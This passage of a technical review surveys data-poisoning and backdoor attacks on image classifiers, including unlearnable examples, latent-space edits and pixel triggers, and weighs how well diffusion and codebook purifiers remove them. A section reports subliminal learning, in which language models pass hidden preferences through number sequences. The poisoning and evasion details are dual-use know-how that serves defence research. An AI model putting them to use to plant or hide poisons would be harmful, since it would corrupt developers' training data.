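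The optimiser starts with the coarsest layer and gradually adds finer ones. The pyramid still allows fine patterns because its finest layer has full resolution, but it makes broad shapes easier to find first. The researchers also flip and crop the images and add noise to them during optimisation. They report that gradient matching alone gave images too closely fitted to one model, and that these changes solved the problem.

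They used large pretrained models with frozen weights and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. With one synthetic image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, accuracies were as follows, in percent:

| Model used to make the images | CLIP | DINO-v2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.0 | 56.4 | 59.7 | 39.5 |
| DINO-v2 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| EVA-02 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 51.8 |
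| MoCo-v3 | 41.4 | 66.9 | 57.2 | 63.2 |
| None (random photographs) | 31.7 | 50.3 | 37.7 | 38.8 |

Most of the images transferred well, but those made with CLIP were hardly better for MoCo-v3 than random photographs. All four models are vision transformers of the same standard size, so this failure has more to do with what they had learned than with a large difference in architecture.

Distillation researchers have since turned largely to diffusion models, as *Disentangled Embedding Optimization for Diffusion-Based Dataset Distillation* (2026) recounts. In *DIVER*, Xia, Shu and colleagues (2026) apply the filter after distillation. They encode the finished images into a latent space, add noise, and let a diffusion model denoise them, which they say removes patterns specific to one architecture. They report much better transfer. But the diffusion model also receives the class label and can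 add realistic content, so the improvement may not come from filtering.

A method's use of a latent space doesn't by itself show that the space helps samples transfer. *Dataset Distillation in Latent Space* (Duan, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) moved distillation into a latent space mainly to save time and memory. The method uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to shrink each image to a code a forty-eighth of its size. It optimises the codes with a small network that takes them as input, and decodes them only at the end. Distilled codes and distilled images performed similarly when there were equal numbers of each. Part of the method's advantage comes from storing 48 codes in the space of one image, which gives the final network far more to learn from.

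*Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors* (2025) makes the stronger claim that images distilled with a diffusion model are "architecture-agnostic", because the method doesn't match the training of any particular classifier. This argument is based on how the images are made, and it doesn't show that different networks benefit equally from them.

### Pixel patterns that need no trained surrogate

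Some unlearnable examples reach many architectures with nothing but simple pixel patterns. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, generate noise from a rule in which each new value depends on eight earlier ones:

$$x_t = \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_8 x_{t-8}$$

These nine values form a 3 by 3 pixel window. The rule starts from random numbers along two edges of the picture and fills in the rest as the window moves across it. Each class has its own coefficients $\beta$, one set for each colour channel. Pictures of the same class therefore get different noise that follows the same rules.

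The noise looks complicated but is easy to recognise. A filter that computes the rule's weighted sum and subtracts the actual value gives exactly zero on noise generated by that rule. A convolutional network can learn such filters early in training and use them to predict the labels, without learning what the pictures show. The noise is made without a classifier, so it does not depend on any classifier's architecture.

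The researchers scaled the noise to change each pixel value by roughly 5 out of 255 and added it to all of CIFAR-10's training pictures. They compared it with two patterns that are the same for every picture in a class: sixteen coloured blocks, and random noise. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test images.

| Victim | Autoregressive noise | Sixteen blocks | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
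| ResNet-18 | 11.8 | 15.8 | 18.5 |
| VGG-19 | 12.4 | 19.9 | 82.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 9.2 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| MobileNet | 15.2 | 19.7 | 46.6 |
| EfficientNet | 13.5 | 16.9 | 86.9 |
| DenseNet | 14.9 | 24.2 | 10.0 |
| Vision transformer | 19.7 | 25.5 | 74.5 |

Autoregressive noise kept the accuracy of all seven networks below 20 percent, including the transformer. Two kinds of noise made with a ResNet-18 surrogate left the transformer at about 41 percent. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues were surprised by the transformer result because they had designed the autoregressive noise for convolutions. The noise may have worked because their transformer applies the same linear map to every patch of 4 by 4 pixels, and a patch that size is large enough for the map to detect a rule spanning 3 by 3 pixels.

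Random noise is just as independent by construction, but its effect depended heavily on the architecture. It nearly ruined DenseNet and barely affected EfficientNet.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, had already tried to explain why unlearnable examples work. They trained a linear classifier on only the noise from several earlier methods. It predicted the labels for 91.5 to 100 percent of the training samples, compared with 49.9 percent for the clean pictures. Flat boundaries can almost completely separate the noise of different classes, so a network can use the noise as a shortcut.

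To check that such a shortcut is enough, they made one without a network. Each class gets its own corner of a high-dimensional cube, and each picture gets a random point near its class's corner. The method turns the point's coordinates into a grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks and adds the grid faintly to the picture. Making this noise for CIFAR-10 takes less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise.

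VGG-11 trained on these pictures reached 28.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 13.5, ResNet-50 14.9 and DenseNet-121 10.6. All four reach 91 percent or more when trained on clean data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues didn't test a transformer, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested one with a very similar sixteen-block pattern.

The blocks were essential. Without them, the noise was still linearly separable, but accuracy stayed high when the victim used random crops and flips. Linear separability isn't enough, because the pattern has to survive the victim's data augmentation. This may also partly explain why random noise failed on some networks, although it doesn't explain why others learned it.

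The blocks and GLaD's generator both limit fine detail, but fine patterns can transfer too. Autoregressive noise has structure at the scale of a few pixels, and it worked on every architecture tested. Fine detail probably hurts transfer when an optimiser has fitted it to one network, not simply because it is fine.

### An untrained classifier as the surrogate

van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*, use a surrogate that has learned nothing. Their method, ShortcutGen, trains a network $\mathcal{G}$ to produce faint noise for any picture $x$:

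$$\min_{\mathcal{G}} \ \mathcal{L}\big(F_{init}(x + \mathcal{G}(x)),\, y\big)$$

$F_{init}$ is a ResNet-18 with random weights that never change. This random network can't recognise the object, so the noise has to contain its own signal to make the network give the correct label $y$. When a trained ResNet-18 replaced the random one, the noise cut the victim's accuracy by only 2 percent. The researchers suspect that a trained classifier lets $\mathcal{G}$ strengthen features that help to recognise the object.

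The best version combined noise made with and without data augmentation. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

| Victim | Clean data | After full training | Highest during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 91.4 | 9.9 | 30.8 |
| Small convolutional network | 67.6 | 13.6 | 46.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 77.4 | 11.0 | 43.2 |
| WideResNet | 95.6 | 5.9 | 38.3 |

Accuracy fell to around chance on all four by the end of training, but its peak was three to seven times as high. How well the protection works can therefore depend on when the victim stops training. ShortcutGen uses a ResNet-18 with random weights, so its design doesn't guarantee that it is independent of architecture, and the test didn't include a transformer.

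These pixel methods show that good transfer doesn't require a latent space, at least for unlearnable examples. They alter the entire training set, which gives every network many chances to learn the pattern. Backdoors usually have to work with far fewer altered pictures, and results with simple pixel triggers have varied much more from network to network.

### The same architecture with different starting weights

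The tests above mostly train each victim from random weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, asked what happens if the victim starts from a network already trained on ImageNet and then retrains all its layers on the altered pictures. They used ResNet-18 in both cases, with these accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Pixel method | Random starting weights | ImageNet starting weights |
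|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.4 | 61.8 |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.7 | 82.7 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.2 | 74.5 |
| Linearly separable noise | 13.5 | 54.2 |
| BAIT, their own method | 10.2 | 14.4 |

One method left the pretrained network's accuracy almost unchanged from the 84.1 percent it reaches on clean data. For linearly separable noise, the starting weights mattered far more than the architecture. With random starting weights, accuracy varied by only 4 points between ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121. Switching ResNet-18 to pretrained weights raised its accuracy by 41 points.

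A pretrained network already has features for recognising animals and vehicles, so it can learn the labels from the pictures' content before it starts relying on the noise. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy fell steadily. Accuracy also depended on what the network had learned beforehand. With linearly separable noise, a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 60.6 percent, while one pretrained on house numbers, which are less useful for recognising animals, reached 38.5 percent.

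A mismatch between surrogate and victim isn't the main cause of the weak results. When the researchers made error-minimising noise with a pretrained surrogate, the pretrained victim still reached 59.8 percent accuracy. The robust version of the noise improved more, lowering accuracy from 74.5 to 56.1 percent, but remained weak. Linearly separable noise is made without a surrogate, so it can't have this mismatch.

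BAIT gets around the problem by tying the noise to wrong labels. If $x^i$ is a picture of class $i$ and $\delta^j$ is the noise for a different class $j$, it solves

$$\min_\delta \ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^i + \delta^j),\, y^j)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^i + \delta^i),\, y^i)\big]$$

BAIT changes only pixels, by at most 8 out of 255. It trains the surrogate $f_\theta$ on pictures with the noise for their own class, then adjusts the noise until the surrogate classifies a bird with the frog noise as a frog. Noise this strong can override what the network has already learned about birds. In the published training set, each picture keeps its correct label and gets the noise for its own class. BAIT also worked better than earlier methods on other pretrained architectures, including three transformers, although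 unlearnable examples were generally less effective on transformers.

### Hidden signals in text

Starting weights also matter for language models. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, a student model picked up a teacher's favourite animal from number sequences. This built on work by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original set-up, in which a prompt gave the teacher its preference. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but largely not otherwise.

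Their theory explains why a shared start should help. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta$, and $A$ is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The outputs then differ by about $A\Delta$. With squared error as the loss, a student that imitates the teacher moves its weights in the direction $A^\top A \Delta$, and the overlap with the teacher's own change is

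$$\Delta \cdot (A^\top A \Delta) = \|A\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

To a first approximation, the student can't move away from the teacher, even if the training data have nothing to do with cats. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts from unrelated weights.

Later experiments have found transfer between different base models, but it is often weak. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. A Llama model did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters, and found no transfer to a model from another family. Answers from a teacher trained to count letters improved a student with the same base model by 16.8 points in one set-up and 32.5 in another.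 The student from another family, Nemotron, reached 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 for its control, even though it could learn the task well when trained on it directly.

The form of the training data can change this. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, which carry more information than the words alone. The preference then transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base model brought no consistent advantage. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites a 2026 study in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, and another in which they passed to a different model more readily through prose than through numbers. Unlike the results from GLaD's untrained generators, those results suggest that meaningful content can help an effect transfer, at least in text.

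## Whether cleaning the data removes changes made in latent space

Editing a latent code may help a poison survive data cleaning more than it helps the poison transfer between architectures. A common cleaning method is purification, in which the developer passes the training images through a generative model and trains on the output. This removes most pixel noise. InvLBA and DiffUE, which both edit latent codes, kept much of their effect when researchers tried to clean the images, but it isn't certain that the latent space was the reason.

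### How a purifier removes a change

A diffusion purifier adds noise to a picture and then removes the noise step by step. If the picture $x$ carries a hidden change $\delta$, the noisy version is

$$\tilde{x}_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,(x + \delta) + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a_t$ sets how much of the picture remains. Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, explain the trade-off. With too little noise the change survives, and with too much the picture loses its content. They found that several rounds with a little noise worked better than one round with a lot.

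The noise alone doesn't erase the change. Suppose the change shifts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 80, ten times the shift. Someone who knew the pattern of shifts could still detect it by combining all the values, because it would stand out by $8\sqrt{3072}/80 \approx 5.5$ standard deviations. The denoising network normally hasn't learned the pattern, so it removes the pattern along with the noise and fills in values typical of its training images.

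An experiment in *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation. They trained a purifier on pictures that carried the BadNets trigger and used it to clean a dataset poisoned with the same trigger. The backdoor still worked 99.76 percent of the time. The same purifier cut the success rate of four other attacks to below 2 percent.

A purifier should therefore be unlikely to remove a change that leaves the picture looking natural. If an edit to the latent code makes the light on a frog slightly warmer, the result resembles many pictures of frogs in the denoising network's training data. In the extreme case, the defender uses the attacker's own generator and replaces each picture with the closest one the generator can produce. The poisoned picture came from that generator, so it is left unchanged.

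This reasoning can fail. Unusual codes can make a generator produce pictures that it would almost never produce from ordinary codes, and a diffusion purifier favours pictures that are likely, not just possible. A purifier with a different latent space, or one trained on other data, may also treat the attacker's pictures as unusual. A stronger purifier can add enough noise to replace some of a picture's content, or learn to undo one kind of change.

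Purification also seldom recovers the original picture. For adversarial examples, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect a change. What remains of the change could in principle act as a new trigger. Zhou and colleagues tested this by purifying triggered test pictures the same way as the training data, and the success rates of all five attacks stayed below 5 percent.

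### InvLBA after DataElixir

Xiang and colleagues cleaned their poisoned datasets with DataElixir and trained new victims. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-S | 98.27 | 78.28 | 19.99 |
| ImageNet-10-S | 72.44 | 51.20 | 21.24 |
| CelebA-S | 97.56 | 81.50 | 16.06 |

In its own tests, DataElixir cut the average success rate of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 to 1.5 percent. One of them, which slightly warps the picture instead of adding a pattern, fell to 1 percent. Seven of the eight attacks used false labels, which DataElixir relies on to find poisons. That may be part of why InvLBA looks very resistant by comparison.

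DataElixir puts each picture through five rounds of adding and removing noise and keeps the last ten images from each round. A classifier trained on the poisoned data then labels all 50. If a picture of a bird carries a trigger and the false label "airplane", the classifier's prediction should change to "bird" once the trigger is gone. DataElixir flags pictures whose predictions change like this, or whose predictions all contradict the given label. It returns the other pictures to the training set unaltered.

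A correctly labelled poison needn't cause any such change. A picture of a frog with a "frog" trigger still shows a frog after the trigger is removed, so DataElixir may return the poisoned picture to the training set as it was. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many of their poisons DataElixir flagged or replaced. If it missed most of them, InvLBA survived because its labels were correct, and the test is little evidence of whether its latent change can survive regeneration.

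DataElixir found 93 percent of the poisons in the one clean-label attack that Zhou and colleagues tested, a label-consistent backdoor. But that attack was probably already weak. It succeeded only 11 percent of the time after a different defence that detected poisons no better than chance, while the other seven attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

Xiang and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by testing DataElixir against a clean-label pixel attack on the same datasets, and by regenerating every poisoned picture, whether or not DataElixir flagged it. Without a control network trained on clean data, it is also unclear how much of the attack's remaining success comes from poisoning.

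### DiffUE after LUE, UEraser and grayscale conversion

The evidence from DiffUE is better, because Meerza and colleagues applied the same countermeasures to DiffUE and to error-minimising pixel noise, which has the same training objective. The purifier they used, LUE, is the one by Jiang and colleagues. At each denoising step it pulls the picture back towards the protected version, by moving the step's average output $\mu_t$ to

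$$\mu_t - \sigma_t^2\,\nabla\big(\lambda_1 D_{pixel} + \lambda_2 D_{percept}\big)$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the step, $D_{pixel}$ is the pixel distance to the protected picture, $D_{percept}$ is the distance to it in the features of another network, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly each distance counts.

They also tried methods that don't use a generative model. Grayscale conversion removes colour differences, and UEraser trains on strongly augmented pictures chosen to raise the loss. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Without a countermeasure, both error-minimising noise and DiffUE keep accuracy near chance.

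| Training data | Gaussian filter | Grayscale | UEraser | LUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.26 | 91.65 | 92.78 | 91.17 |
| Error-minimising noise | 32.71 | 83.23 | 90.23 | 90.33 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 28.53 | 63.87 | 87.39 | 89.57 |
| Stable error-minimising noise | 24.22 | 34.23 | 81.56 | 89.29 |
| DiffUE | 12.43 | 13.99 | 14.19 | 33.97 |

LUE almost completely removed all three kinds of pixel noise. It also weakened DiffUE, but accuracy stayed 57 points below that for clean data. Grayscale conversion and UEraser restored hardly any accuracy.

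The gap under LUE is too large for small differences in set-up to explain. The results for the simpler countermeasures are less certain, because Meerza and colleagues restored less accuracy with them than Jiang and colleagues did. With robust noise, grayscale conversion raised accuracy to 93 percent in Jiang's tests and to only 64 percent in Meerza's. With ordinary error-minimising noise, JPEG compression raised it to about 82 percent in Jiang's tests and 45 percent in Meerza's. With DiffUE, accuracy reached 17 percent after JPEG compression, and harsher settings might have restored more.

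LUE may also be a poor match for DiffUE. LUE steers its output towards the protected picture's features, on the assumption that the hidden change is tiny and invisible, so a picture close to the protected one is also close to the original. But DiffUE changes the overall content code, and this steering could preserve that change. A purifier without it might do better.

Some pixel changes resist LUE too. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested LUE on one-pixel shortcuts, which alter a tiny spot in each picture, and accuracy recovered to only 58.6 percent. AVATAR, an older diffusion purifier, restored accuracy to 87.9 percent. So LUE's failure on DiffUE doesn't mean other purifiers would fail, and latent edits aren't the only changes that can survive one purifier. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*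 (2025) describes protective noise designed to disrupt the purifier.

Coarseness alone doesn't explain DiffUE's resistance either. Linearly separable noise is also coarse, with blocks 8 pixels wide, but LUE still restored accuracy to 92.4 percent. The blocks have sharp edges that natural pictures lack, so resistance may depend on how natural the change looks. A smooth pixel pattern made without a generator would be a good test of this.

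### A purifier that learns the change

To build BridgePure, Wang and colleagues run a public protection tool on some unprotected pictures, then train a diffusion model to recover each original from its protected version. The method doesn't assume that the hidden change looks unnatural.

With 4,000 pairs, BridgePure restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 92.9 and 93.9 percent for nine kinds of unlearnable examples, compared with 94.0 percent for clean data. With 500 pairs, accuracy exceeded 93 percent for seven of the nine.

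The same approach could in principle undo DiffUE, since it learns whatever change the tool makes. This is still a prediction, because the tests only used unlearnable examples made with small or sparse pixel changes. The approach also needs access to the tool to produce pairs of clean and altered images. That access is realistic when the tool is a public protection service, but a developer facing an unknown poisoner has no such pairs.

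### Rebuilding pictures from a codebook

*PureVQ-GAN* (September 2025) is a purifier that adds no noise. Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PureVQ-GAN*, encode each CIFAR-10 picture as a grid of 8 by 8 vectors. They replace every vector $v$ with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 512 vectors $e_k$,

$$v \ \to\ \arg\min_{e_k} \|v - e_k\|_2$$

and a decoder rebuilds the picture from these entries. A discriminator, as in a GAN, keeps the output sharp.

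The replacement works like rounding. Suppose the entries were the numbers 0, 1 and 2. If a value of 1.0 were changed to 1.2, it would be rounded back to 1, but if it were changed to 1.7, it would be rounded up to 2. Choosing one of 512 entries takes 9 bits, so the grid can hold at most 576 bits, compared with 24,576 in the original picture.

The attacks in the tests poisoned 1 percent of the training data. The table shows how often they succeeded, in percent:

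| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Diffusion purifier | PureVQ-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching (Witches' Brew) | 44.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Narcissus | 43.95 | 1.78 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 46.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on clean pictures was 91 to 95 percent. PureVQ-GAN needs only one pass per picture, and Branch and colleagues report that this makes it more than 50 times faster than purifiers that refine a picture over hundreds of steps.

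All three attacks make small changes to pixels rather than editing a generator's latent code. JPEG compression stopped them almost as well as PureVQ-GAN did, so they are too fragile to show which purifier removes poison best. PureVQ-GAN's main advantage over JPEG was 1 to 3 points of clean accuracy. PureVQ-GAN also purifies test pictures, which could remove Narcissus's trigger from them even if the model had learned it.

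Cleaning may or may not remove latent edits. If an edit is large enough to select different codebook entries, the decoder will faithfully rebuild the edited content. But rounding removes small changes whether or not they look natural, so it might remove the small shifts that DiffUE makes. The codebook may also be less restrictive than it appears, since Branch and colleagues report a typical reconstruction error below 2.6 out of 255, which is hard to reconcile with 576 bits per picture.

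### Cleaning once for every victim

Zhou and colleagues point out that developers can clean a dataset once and train any number of networks on it. The cleaned files are ordinary pictures, so cleaning doesn't depend on the victim's architecture. By contrast, developers who repair backdoored models, for example by pruning neurons, have to repeat the work for each network.

By design, data cleaning doesn't depend on the victim network's architecture, though there are exceptions. DataElixir uses a classifier to decide which pictures to replace, and LUE compares pictures through another network's features. A cleaned dataset also may not be equally safe for every victim network. If a purifier leaves traces of the poison, some networks may learn them more readily than others. The results for PureVQ-GAN all come from ResNet-18, and DataElixir's tests paired each dataset with one architecture, so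 neither compares architectures on the same dataset.

### Defending against an unknown attack

A developer who doesn't know the attack can start by checking where the data came from. InvLBA leaves the original photographs unchanged, so anyone who has them can discard the supplied variations and make new ones with a trusted generator. This removes the poison regardless of which latent space the attacker used. The generator's history also matters, because a published diffusion model can produce poisoned pictures. A purifier's history matters too, as the BadNets experiment showed. Zhou and colleagues recommend training purifiers on data from diverse sources if no trusted data are available.

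The purifier's training data needn't closely resemble the pictures it cleans. Jiang and colleagues trained one on house numbers, and it still raised accuracy from 21 to 89 percent on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) trains its autoencoder on the unlearnable pictures themselves, so it needs no outside data. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it restored accuracy to between 83 and 90 percent. *ECLIPSE* (2024) uses a very small set of clean pictures. According to that paper, many earlier defences work only on certain poisons.

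Developers can also train separate models on data from different sources and compare them on a small trusted test set. This should easily expose unlearnable examples, because they lower accuracy on clean data. It would probably miss a backdoor such as InvLBA, which hardly affects that accuracy. The models would differ noticeably only on pictures with the trigger, which the developer doesn't have. None of these papers tests this defence.

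Another option is to look for unusual clusters in a classifier's feature space, though the results depend heavily on the features. Activation clustering, which groups the activations of a network trained on the suspect data, flagged 49 percent of the poisons in DataElixir's CIFAR-10 tests, but also 49 percent of the clean pictures. Spectral signatures, a method that flags pictures that stand out along the main direction of variation, did better. On Tiny ImageNet it caught 94.5 percent of the BadNets poisons, but with the few that remained, the attack still succeeded 99.5 percent of the time.

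Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, learn the features without labels, so that false labels can't distort them. They then model how the features $\phi(x)$ of each class are distributed and compute

$$s(x) = \frac{p_y(\phi(x))}{\max_{y' \neq y}\, p_{y'}(\phi(x))}$$

for a picture with label $y$. A mislabelled bird scores low because it lies among other birds. A heavily distorted picture scores high because it lies far from every other class. After finding the class under attack, the method removes the suspicious pictures, trains on the rest and fine-tunes on relabelled ones.

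The average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.5 percent. The label-consistent backdoor fell from 99.33 to 0.06 percent, but Sabolić and colleagues used the version with adversarial perturbations, which push the poisons away from the clean pictures. A GAN blend that still looks like a frog, or a natural-looking picture from InvLBA, may stay among the clean pictures. The method also assumes a single target class, so it doesn't suit unlearnable examples that alter every class. When only 0.1 percent of the data carried the BadNets trigger, the method failed to find the target class, and the attack still succeeded 99 percent of the time.
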